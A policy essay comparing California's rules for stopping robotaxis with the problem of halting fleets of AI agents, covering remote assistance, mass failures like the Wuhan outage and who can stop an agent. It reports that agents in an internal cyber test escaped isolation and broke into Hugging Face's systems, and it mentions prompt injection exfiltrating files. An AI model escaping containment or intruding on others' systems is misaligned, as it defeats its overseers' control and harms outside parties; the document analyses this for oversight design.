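# Robotaxi stop rules as a precedent for shutting down fleets of AI agents

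## How robotaxi fleets and AI agent fleets are run

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. One company, the operator, runs each fleet. Every vehicle in the fleet uses the same driving software, and the operator can send instructions to all of them. The largest such fleet in the United States belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A robotaxi has no human driver to pull over when a police officer waves or to stay home when the streets flood, so California has written rules on who may stop these vehicles, how quickly an operator must respond, and how much of a fleet a regulator may take off the road.

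An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a web browser, computer code or online accounts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how businesses and individuals already use agents widely to write software, run commercial activities and handle personal errands. Agents also run as fleets, with one operator running many copies on the same software. The law on stopping them is much less developed than the law on stopping robotaxis, so the robotaxi rules are worth studying as a precedent. The most prominent statute that covers agents is the European Union's AI Act, and *Regulating AI Agents* argues that existing oversight mechanisms do not give regulators suitable tools to intervene when an agent's actions call for it.

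An AI agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works in a loop: it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that self-driving cars have such loops too. But they stress that a driving system only drives, while a language-model agent can take on almost any task that a computer gives access to.

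### One trip in a robotaxi

A rider enters a destination in an app, and Waymo chooses the pickup and drop-off points. Dispatch, the software that matches vehicles to riders, then sends an available car, which may have to drive some distance empty. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. So for much of the day, nobody is aboard a robotaxi to press a stop button or tell the company that something looks wrong.

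The driving software runs on a computer in the car, so the car can steer and brake without waiting for remote instructions. The car may drive only within its operational design domain, the set of roads, places, hours and weather conditions its permit covers. A company can start with quiet streets in good weather and later ask to expand the domain, and a regulator can shrink it again.

Suppose a crane blocks one lane of a street, a worker is waving traffic through the other, and a robotaxi's software finds no clear way to proceed. The car can send a question to remote assistance staff, who answer or advise it but do not steer it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff respond to requests from the driving software rather than watching any vehicle continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice. Some of them form an Event Response Team, based entirely in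 the United States, which coordinates with emergency crews and handles the aftermath of collisions.

Waymo reports a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American remote assistance centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures exclude the time a request waits for a free person and the time that person needs to understand the scene. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 cars. This ratio works as long as the cars rarely need help at the same time.

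If advice does not solve the problem, the vehicle should enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state that usually means a stop. Ideally it stops at the kerb, but sometimes it stops in traffic. California calls the worst of these stops "vehicle immobilization". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes this as a stop in an active travel lane from which a driverless car cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, at the scene or remotely. A stopped robotaxi still obstructs the road, so stopping can make matters worse, for example in front of a fire station.

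Most trips involve none of this. The rider gets out, and dispatch sends the car to the next pickup or back to its depot.

### One task for an AI agent

An agent service runs a model on the operator's servers in a data centre. Each running copy of an agent, called an instance, is only loosely comparable to one vehicle because it has no machine of its own. The same servers process many instances at once, and the instances differ mainly in their instructions and their records of what they have done so far.

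The model alone can only produce output. Reid and colleagues describe two further layers of software that turn it into an agent. The harness translates the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model in a loop. It can also include checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person's approval. The scaffold gives the model access to tools and services, such as a search engine, a memory store or a payment system. Many of these tools need credentials, meaning the passwords, access keys or card details that let an agent act in someone's name.

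An AI agent involves three parties. The operator runs the service. The deployer is a business or person who uses the agent for their own purposes, such as a shop that has one answer customers. The user is whoever interacts with the agent, and may be the deployer or a stranger. European law further divides the operator's role between the provider of the model and the provider of the system that contains it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen an existing problem in which each party along the chain lacks information that another holds. A robotaxi service has no real equivalent of the deployer. Waymo's riders choose where the car goes, but they do not write its instructions or give it their passwords.

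Gardhouse and colleagues open with an example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude the job of running an office vending machine. The agent was to stock things that employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. If an employee asks for an unusual soft drink, the message reaches the instance as input, and the model plans a search for a supplier. The harness runs the search and returns the results. The model selects a product, the harness places the order using the credentials it holds, and the model sets a price on a later turn of the loop. No person approves any of these steps unless someone has added a checkpoint.

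Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. Anthropic repeated the trial some months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices were much better. At *Wall Street Journal* headquarters, however, the same system gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

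The sums are trivial, but a person trying to stop such an agent would face difficulties that a traffic officer does not. Nothing crashed, and most of the individual actions (a purchase, a discount) were the kind the agent was there to perform. Ending the instance after it has ordered fish does not cancel the order. The second trial involved two agents, and in larger systems an instance can start sub-agents, further instances that each take on a piece of the task. Halting the first instance does not necessarily halt the rest.

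### Three sizes of stop

The smallest intervention is a local stop, in which someone near the problem halts one vehicle or instance, or asks for it to be halted. For robotaxis, California's AB 1777, a 2024 law, requires operators to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency responders and provides for remote staff to be able to immobilise a vehicle. A firefighter who sees a robotaxi approaching a hose can therefore ask for that car to be stopped while the rest of the fleet keeps running. Similarly, a user who notices a strange purchase by an AI agent can end the session without affecting the agent's other users.

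A partial stop withdraws a fleet from one area, one kind of task or one group of users and leaves the rest running. Waymo went through one in November 2026. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three of its vehicles had entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its other markets but kept its service on ordinary streets running. Similarly, the operator of the vending machine system could remove the payment tool from every agent instance and leave the search tool in place, or cut off a single deployer whose agents were causing trouble.

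Fleet-wide suspension halts every unit an operator runs, or every unit in one jurisdiction. The standard example is Cruise, a robotaxi company funded by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then moved again, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. California took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to run without a human driver, and its passenger service did not return.

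An operator of AI agents could do the same by ceasing to serve the model. Each instance would then fail at its next turn of the loop, because the harness would call the model and get no output. In one respect this is easier than stopping cars, which need working onboard software to stop safely. But it is easy only while the model runs on servers that the operator controls. If other people have copies of the model, switching off the operator's servers leaves those copies running.

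### The authorities over robotaxis

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), one of the three public bodies that matter most for the American rules, decides whether a company may put driverless vehicles on the state's roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, the stage at which a company may charge passengers. In June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver, by the California State Assembly's count, and six had received permits to test without one. Far fewer held deployment permits, and Waymo was one of them. Under rules the DMV finalised on April 28, 2026, a car of ordinary weight must cover 50,000 test miles with a driver before its maker can move up to either driverless permit.

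The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the passenger service itself. In August 2023, it approved Cruise's expansion to round-the-clock commercial service. An operator that carries paying passengers needs the consent of both state bodies.

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports and oversees recalls. A robotaxi recall can consist of a software change. In August 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation into abrupt braking by Cruise vehicles after the company issued a software recall.

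The California DMV has authority only within the state, so its freeway order of November 2026 applied to Waymo only in California. Waymo itself decided to pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

### How large the fleets are

By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, up from more than 400,000 in February. Its fleet had grown from 3,000 vehicles to roughly 4,000 by October. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) relays a report that the company wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027.

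The best current count of Waymo's markets is 15 US cities, which Hong (2026) took from Waymo's own map at the end of October for *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Published counts differed at the start of September, when service opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas, while *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gave 14 cities. Service opened in Las Vegas on September 14, according to *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (Chen, 2026).

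Waymo's rides are much more concentrated in California than a map of its service areas suggests. The company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, which Hubbard calculates as about 357,000 a week. That is roughly seven in ten of its rides, based on the national figure for November. A California regulator could therefore halt most of Waymo's service by suspending it in the state, even though it has no authority over the company's other cities.

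Fleets of AI agents are harder to count than robotaxi fleets. The number of account holders is a poor guide, since one person can run several instances, each instance can start sub-agents, and the total changes from minute to minute. Waymo has to buy and equip each car it adds to its fleet, while an agent operator can start new instances as long as it has servers to run them on. An agent's work also isn't confined to a territory, as a taxi's is, so it may not be obvious which regulator's order would apply to it.

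Reid and colleagues sort agent systems by how far one organisation's control extends. At one end, a single organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone, as an insurer might with agents that process claims internally. A robotaxi fleet is close to this end, and the rules for stopping it rely on there being one company to call that can reach every car. At the other end, agents work across the open internet among other people's agents, with no central authority over them. The robotaxi rules have been tested by several years of blocked streets, crashes and suspensions, and the question is which lessons from stopping robotaxis also apply to fleets of AI agents.

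## Stopping one vehicle or one agent on the spot

In California, only emergency response officials have the right to halt a single robotaxi. AB 1777 uses this term for dispatchers, police officers and first responders, including firefighters and ambulance crews. A driver stuck behind a stalled robotaxi can only call the company or 911.

AB 1777 added the duties that make the right usable to the Vehicle Code as section 38751, which FindLaw reproduces in full. They apply only to vehicles with no human operator aboard. In April 2026 the California DMV wrote them into two sets of rules. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers test fleets, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers fleets in commercial service, such as Waymo's.

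### Identifying the car

An officer who finds a robotaxi stopped across a junction needs to know which company runs it and whether the software is still driving. The number plate and company markings help identify the company, and the car must also be able to display or transfer its owner's or operator's details to police. An indicator inside the cabin must show when the automated system is engaged. The rules mention exterior marker lamps only "if applicable", so the officer may have to look through the window to see whether the system is on.

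Most of the other information an officer needs should be in the first-responder interaction plan, a manual that each operator publishes and makes available to local police and fire services. California has required these plans since 2018, but the California State Assembly notes that the 2026 rules call for much more detail. A plan must now include pictures or diagrams of the vehicle and the emergency phone number. It must explain how to approach the car safely, switch off autonomous mode, check that it is off, disconnect the power and help passengers out. It must also cover where rescuers may cut into the bodywork. The operator must review the plan every year and update it after incidents that involve first responders.

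First responders don't have time to read a manual in an emergency, so a plan's usefulness depends on the training that goes with it. Operators have to supply material for that training. But the rules standardise what a plan contains, not the procedure for switching off a car, so an officer in a city with several robotaxi companies may have to learn several procedures.

### Thirty seconds to an answer

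Public agencies can reach the operator on a dedicated telephone line, which is free to them and open whenever the operator has a driverless car on a public road. An official standing near the car can also use its two-way voice device. In either case, a member of the remote staff must answer within 30 seconds. The statute exempts heavy goods vehicles from the voice-device requirement, but their operators still need the telephone line.

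The person who answers must have "situational awareness", which neither the statute nor the DMV's list of terms defines. It presumably means knowing where the car is and what is happening around it. Section 38751 requires awareness of all the operator's vehicles on public roads, but the DMV's rules require it only for the vehicle in question. Only the DMV's version is realistic for a fleet of 4,000 cars. The operator must also monitor the status of every car continuously, but software can do that. Waymo's request-based remote assistance therefore seems compatible with the rule.

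Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The DMV's rules on remote assistants also require them to be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there with no autonomous functions running. Such a stop can block the road, so the power to move the car matters as much as the power to stop it.

The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call. Neither section 38751 nor the matching DMV provisions set a deadline for stopping the vehicle, so an operator could answer immediately, spend several minutes finding the right car and still comply. The requirement is still an improvement on December 2025, when one dispatcher's call to Waymo stayed on hold for 53 minutes.

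Remote staff must be able to follow instructions from any first responder, including a firefighter, but the rules explicitly require them to comply only with police, and only during a traffic stop or vehicle inspection. In those two situations, they may not move the car until an officer tells them to. The DMV would probably respond if an operator ignored a fire captain, but the wording of the rules gives a firefighter less to rely on than an officer at a traffic stop.

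Under Section 38751, the DMV may not renew or reinstate a permit, or approve a larger operational design domain, unless the operator certifies that it complies with these duties. But a commercial deployment permit never needs renewal, because it stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. An established operator therefore must certify compliance only when it wants to expand or get its permit back. That may be often enough for Waymo, which keeps adding territory.

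Operators can also stop a car for their own reasons. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) reported that police accused teenage passengers of drinking and firing water bead guns during a ride in San Mateo. Waymo had contacted the police, and the car waited in a parking lot until officers arrived.

### What an officer can do alone

Without help from the operator's staff, an officer's options depend on how the company built the car. Some vehicles have an override system that lets a person at the scene move them. Under the adopted text, if a car has an override, the operator must train police and firefighters to use it and give them access in an emergency, so that they can immobilise the car completely or get it out of the way. These provisions don't require companies to fit an override. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen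 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a press release, lists access to manual override systems among the requirements without saying that the duty applies only to cars that have one.

On a car with no override, an officer can follow the interaction plan to switch off autonomous mode or disconnect the power. Both methods are meant for a car that has already stopped. A car without power also has to be towed, and the plan must explain how to coordinate the tow with remote staff, so the officer still needs the telephone. The plan must also explain how responders can remove the car from the road "independently or in concert with" those staff. The "or" appears to allow a plan that always requires the operator's help to move the car.

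An officer can try to stop a moving car by signaling to it, as with any driver. Operators must certify that their software responds to roadway situations in compliance with the Vehicle Code, but the Highway Patrol found before the freeway ban of November 2026 that it does not always do so. If the software misreads the signal and no override is within reach, only the operator's staff can stop the car safely.

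Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, pointed out that existing law did not require operators to send help to the scene when a robotaxi crashes or blocks a road, which can leave the job to local emergency crews. Conklin, a lobbyist for California's cities, was arguing for SB 1246, a bill that sets standards for remote operators and local incident technicians. The bill is now law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), it requires stronger operator support from 2028 and allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. That limit is the closest these rules come to a deadline for clearing the road, while the deadline for answering the phone is 30 seconds.

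Other places are following. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders there. There is no nationwide standard yet, but Representative Kevin Mullin proposed one in July 2026, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

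### When the duties began

The telephone line, the voice device and the 30-second answer became mandatory on July 1, 2026. Section 38751 and both sets of DMV rules give that date, as do a California State Assembly bill analysis and Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

Some published accounts give a different effective date. NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can't Run from the Law* (2026) described the new rules as effective on May 1. The confusion is understandable because the DMV adopted the package on April 28, with some provisions in force immediately and others phased in later.

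Police may issue an operator a notice of noncompliance after a traffic violation, but the notice only records the violation and does not stop the car. Sources disagree on when the notices start. NBC Palm Springs gives May 1, the State Assembly's hearing paper gives January 1, 2026, and the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech gives July 1. The January date is almost four months before the DMV rules that set out how the notices work, so July 1 is more credible.

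### Who can stop an AI agent

American law has no counterpart to AB 1777 for AI agents. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) found that state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a running system. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, but Perez objects that such provisions rarely specify who may use it. In practice, the power to stop an agent lies with whoever controls something the agent needs.

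An AI agent's user, the closest equivalent to a robotaxi passenger, can end the session or refuse approval at a checkpoint. This works only if the user is watching, and much of an agent's appeal is that nobody has to watch it. People dealing with someone else's agent have even less control. A customer can end the conversation by closing a shop's chat window, but the agent may already have passed an order to another system.

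A deployer has more ways to stop an agent because it supplied the agent's credentials. If a shop's purchasing agent starts placing unwanted orders, the shop can cancel the payment card, change the password or withdraw the agent's access to the supplier's site. Cancelling the card works even if the operator's stop control fails, because the bank will refuse the payment. However, the deployer has to remember every credential it handed over, and sub-agents may keep running with other credentials.

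The platform where an agent acts, such as an online shop or a code repository, can block the agent's account or refuse its connections. It can do this without anyone's permission and without knowing who runs the agent. But a block stops the agent only on that platform. The instance keeps running on the operator's servers and can turn to another site.

That leaves outsiders, who never chose to deal with the agent. Those with their own computer systems can defend them, much as a platform can. But a person whose name an agent is using in fraudulent messages has no system to block the agent from and no account to cancel. They can only find the operator and complain, as a motorist might about a robotaxi that doesn't display its operator's name.

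Perez examined about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, informational, economic and societal harms mostly continued because nobody had the legal or institutional authority to halt the system. For physical harms and for agents, the technical means were mostly missing. Two language models coded the incidents under a protocol that Perez fixed in advance, so the percentages are best treated as rough. Collections of incidents may also overstate the problem, because an agent that somebody halts in time may never appear in one. The finding about agents suggests that a right to stop them would achieve little on its own. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at each site where someone can halt it, so that if one site fails, someone at another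 can still stop the system.

### An intrusion by unidentified agents

In July 2026, an outsider had to stop a group of AI agents. OpenAI was internally testing its models' cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards. It had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they reached the open internet, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

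The first public account described a single system that had strayed from its task. Investigators later counted about 1,200 agents in the test, 700 of which had taken part in the attack. So even after OpenAI knew that the intruders were its own agents, the public did not yet know how many instances had to be halted.

Perez is right to count this as a successful stop that relied on a private firm's own defences, but it was limited. Hugging Face could stop what the agents were doing on its systems, but it could not shut down the agents themselves and did not know whom to ask. A smaller victim without a security team might not have been able to protect even its own systems. A firefighter with a robotaxi stopped on a hose at least knows whom to call, because the company's name is on the car and its phone number is in the plan.

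### A number plate and a phone number for agents

An agent's requests can look like any other traffic to a website. To distinguish them, the agent would need a visible identity that names the operator and includes a code the operator could use to find the particular instance. The website would also need a way to check that the code was genuine. The identity would not have to reveal the user. A number plate similarly means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the owner.

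This kind of identity would help most with agents that misbehave while using their normal channels, for example by placing absurd orders or flooding a help desk with messages. It would probably have helped much less in July. If the operator's software attaches the code, an agent that gets out through some other route will not carry it, whereas a car keeps its plates when it leaves the depot. Platforms could treat automated traffic without a code as suspect, but they would first have to recognise it as automated.

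An emergency contact does not have this weakness, because the victim can use it without knowing who runs the agents. Only a few companies run agents capable of such an intrusion, and Hugging Face could have called each one to ask whether its agents were involved. But calling helps only if the company can find out. According to Perez, OpenAI went four days without tracing the activity to its own test. If Hugging Face had called during that time, OpenAI's staff could have answered within 30 seconds and truthfully said they knew of no problem.

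AB 1777's requirements for continuous monitoring and for a person on the telephone line who knows what the vehicles are doing and can halt them may be more valuable for AI agents than its better-known requirement for the line itself. An agent operator with equivalent duties would need searchable records of what each instance had done, including instances in internal tests, and on-duty staff with the authority to shut instances down, which would cost far more than a telephone number.

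### How many people should be able to stop a machine

Letting anyone who sees a problem stop a vehicle also lets people stop vehicles that are working properly. In 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its hood, without calling anyone or giving a reason. Whatever the merits of the protest, a robotaxi stopped this way blocks the road just as one with a fault does. The State Assembly's paper lists these episodes as vehicle immobilisations, alongside the cars that stopped in the street during a power cut.

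Perez uses the example of the escalator, which anyone may stop by pressing a red button. The danger is usually obvious and stopping is generally safe, although a sudden halt can injure riders. But giving everyone the right to stop a machine does not ensure that anyone will use it. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and nobody pressed the button until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

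A public stop button suits AI agents less well than escalators. An outsider often cannot tell a harmful action from a legitimate one, and a sudden halt can leave a task such as a data transfer half done. Some people also have reasons to make false reports. A business could report a competitor's purchasing agent as dangerous, and a fraudster could try to get a bank's fraud-detection agent switched off. Section 38751 has no procedure for checking that a caller is a firefighter, but a remote worker can at least look for a fire engine on the car's camera feed. The operator of an AI agent has to check the caller's story against its records.

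A sensible division of authority would let each party stop what it controls without giving a reason. If a platform wrongly blocks an agent, the deployer loses access to only one site. Wrongly halting the instance everywhere would do more harm, so an outsider should have to go through the operator, which could pause the agent on a credible report and then end it or let it continue. Pausing is more practical for an agent than for a car because the operator can keep the instance's record of its work and resume from there. A paused agent also doesn't block a street, though somebody may still be waiting for its work.

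The table sets out who can make a local stop, with the California rules for robotaxis and the present position for AI agents.

| Who | What they can stop | Means | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robotaxis** | | | |
| Police or firefighters, through the operator | One car, moving or standing | Emergency line or voice device; remote staff immobilise the car | Answer within 30 seconds; no deadline for the halt |
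| Police or firefighters, alone, if the car has an override | One car within reach | Override system | As soon as they reach the controls |
| Police or firefighters, alone, without an override | One car that is already standing | Switching off autonomous mode or disconnecting power, as the plan explains | Depends on the car and their training |
| Operator's remote staff | One car | Command for a controlled stop | No deadline, except that they must obey police at a traffic stop or inspection |
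| Bystanders | No right to stop a car | Physical obstruction, such as a cone | At once |
| **AI agents** | | | |
| User | Their own session | Ending it or refusing approval | As soon as they notice |
| Deployer | Agents it put to work | Cancelling credentials or removing tools | As soon as it notices and finds every credential |
| Platform | The agent's activity on that platform | Blocking the account or connection | On detection, even if the operator is unknown |
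| Outsider with its own systems | The agent's activity on those systems | Its own security defences | On detection; Hugging Face did not need to know the source |
| Outsider without such systems | Nothing directly | Complaint to the operator, if they can identify it | No deadline for a reply |
| Operator | Any instance on its servers | Ending or pausing the instance | Once it knows which instance is responsible; OpenAI traced the July intrusion four days later |

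## When shared software makes a whole fleet fail at once

A local stop is enough when only one vehicle or AI agent instance has a problem, such as a flat tyre or a careless instruction from one deployer. But the cars in a robotaxi fleet share driving software, maps and the operator's servers. If a car blocks a fire station because of an error in the shared software, towing it away leaves the same error in every other car, and the firefighter who asked for the stop cannot tell that the error is shared.

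When one fault makes many units fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen recount in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry led the study of these failures, and that its first guidance on modelling them dates from 1975. They stress that common causes can defeat redundancy. A second pump protects a reactor if the first one wears out, but not if a flood disables both. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, a study of software in digital control systems, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) break these failures down into a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever exposes several components to that cause. A robotaxi fleet has many coupling mechanisms because its operator builds it from shared parts.

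### How one fault reaches many units

Units with the same software tend to make the same error in the same situation, as when three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure south of San Francisco. Cars meet such a situation at different times, so each failure can look like an isolated incident, and a local stop halts one car while the next one drives towards the same closure. Similarly, a web page that tricks one AI agent into sending a private file to a stranger will probably trick other instances of that agent that open it.

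A fleet can fail much faster when it loses a shared service. If cars depend on a server or network connection that goes down, they can all run into trouble within minutes. The same connection may also carry the operator's commands, in which case remote staff can't halt or move the cars, whatever the law requires. For agents, losing the model itself is fairly harmless, because each instance fails at its next turn, but losing a service that restrains them could be worse. If the software that checks an agent's purchases goes down and the harness doesn't wait for its answer, the agent keeps buying unchecked.

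A bad update can put a new fault into every unit overnight. Operators can limit the damage by sending new software to a few units first and watching them, although a trial in July will miss a fault that appears only in snow.

An outside event can disrupt many units at once even when none of them has a new fault. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, dozens of Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Similarly, if a popular payment service changed its website, thousands of agent instances might fail at the same step and try again.

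### Putting numbers on shared failures

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to calculate the effect. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines β as the share of a unit's failure rate that comes from common causes. The rest comes from failures that affect only that unit.

Suppose each unit in a fleet of 1,000 fails on average once every 10,000 hours, so its failure rate λ is 1/10,000 per hour, and a fraction β of its failures are common to the whole fleet. Separate failures occur at a rate of 1,000 × (1 − β)λ per hour. Common failures occur at a rate of βλ per hour, but each one takes down all 1,000 units, so they add 1,000 × βλ unit failures per hour. The total is 1,000λ, or 0.1 unit failures per hour, for any value of β.

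β changes how the failures cluster. If β is 1%, the whole fleet fails together once in a million hours (about 114 years). If β is 10%, the whole fleet fails together once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years).

| β | Separate failures per hour | Failures of the whole fleet | Average unit failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | None | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.099 | Once in about 114 years | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | Once in about 11 years | 0.1 |

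A regulator who compared these fleets by their average failure rate would find no difference between them. The rate of whole-fleet failures, βλ, also does not depend on the number of cars. In this model, a fleet of 20,000 cars fails as a whole no more often than a fleet of 1,000, but each such failure stops 20 times as many cars.

The same arithmetic can help an operator notice a shared fault early. If all failures were independent, five or more of the 1,000 units would fail within the same hour only about once in 1,500 years. An operator that sees five cars fail in an hour should suspect a common cause long before the hundredth car stops. Rain or heavy traffic would raise the rate, so a real alarm would need a threshold based on the fleet's own records. Counting failures by the hour would also miss an error that shows up once a week in different cities. Finding that error requires comparing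 incident reports by cause, and usually only the operator has all of them.

These numbers are hypothetical. Engineers often estimate β by scoring a system's design and operation against a checklist, because common-cause failures are too rare to count. The model is also crude. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that a common cause strikes every unit, and it ignores the chance that several units fail independently at the same time. Real faults often hit only part of a fleet, so the more detailed alpha-factor model gives separate fractions for failures of two units, three units and so on.

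The calculation also assumes a constant hourly risk, whereas a bad update concentrates the risk on the day of release. It leaves out how long a failure lasts and its consequences. A thousand agents that pause for a minute may annoy a few customers, but a hundred cars that stop on elevated roads are dangerous.

### The Wuhan failure of March 31, 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had its largest fleet in China in Wuhan. *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) put that fleet at more than 1,000 driverless vehicles. On the evening of March 31, 2026, many of them stopped in the road and could not move.

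Police began receiving calls from the public at 8:57 p.m., and traffic and transport officials responded with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 vehicles were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some had stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, but police reported no injuries.

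*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped that evening on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Passengers could open the car doors, but Lu stayed inside because of the traffic. The app still showed the ride as active, and customer service did not answer his repeated calls. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". The trip, which usually takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

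The emergency calls from the cars failed for some passengers and worked for others. Lu called the SOS button "completely useless" and said that calls from the rear screen cut off by themselves, according to an account relayed by Gizmodo. He eventually reached a hotline, waited almost an hour for a specialist who never came, and called the police, who arrived with company staff at about 11 p.m. In Wang's account, the SOS system eventually responded and the car then moved off the main carriageway. Another passenger told the journalist Zeyi Yang, whose post Information Age reproduced, that it took her 30 minutes to reach customer service.

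FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the service's later return to Wuhan, describes a different passenger who got an answer within 20 seconds of pressing the SOS button. The car's screen had promised staff within five minutes, and he had waited ten before pressing it. The person who answered told him about a network fault, offered a refund and let him get out. An answer that fast would have met California's 30-second limit for calls from officials, but the call did nothing to move the car.

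### What caused it and what regulators did

Wuhan's police blamed a system failure and said they were still investigating. The most plausible explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a fault in the driving software, and the messages to passengers about a network problem fit that explanation. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article 凤凰网 published in July, a hundred days after the failure, described the lost connection as the root of the accident and said that it triggered the cars' "minimal risk strategy", which was to stop where they were.

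That is still not an official finding. The city's transport bureau promised on April 2 to publish the results of its investigation, but FintecDaily reported that by early September Baidu had not disclosed the exact cause or what it had changed. It is also unclear why only about a hundred of the fleet's more than a thousand cars stopped. Many of the others may have been off the road that evening, or the fault may have affected only some cars. Without these details, other operators can't tell whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

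If the explanation is right, the failure was itself an accidental mass stop, and local stops could not have helped. Each car may have done what its designers intended. When one car loses its connection, stopping in its lane may be safer than driving on, but a hundred cars stopping at once can block main roads and delay the staff who come to retrieve them. Even specialists were unsure how much Apollo Go's cars relied on outside help. In a comparison published by Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, the writer contrasted Apollo's remote drivers with Waymo's remote assistants, who only advise the car, but did not know what an Apollo car would do if its remote driver failed to respond.

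Baidu's customer service told Wang that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but on April 1 it confirmed that the service had stopped taking orders across the city. Later that month, three national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The agencies told local governments to review their own safety arrangements and strengthen monitoring. China also stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. Existing services could continue, and Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said theirs were running normally.

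By late June, Apollo Go had returned to normal service in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen but not in Nanjing or Hefei, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026). In Wuhan, rows of its cars sat under covers in car parks. The licence freeze eased in July, when the driving software company Momenta obtained a permit to test in Shenzhen, according to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026). Apollo Go reappeared in Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts. Passengers completed trips in one district, but in another they could place an order and then waited a long time without getting a car.

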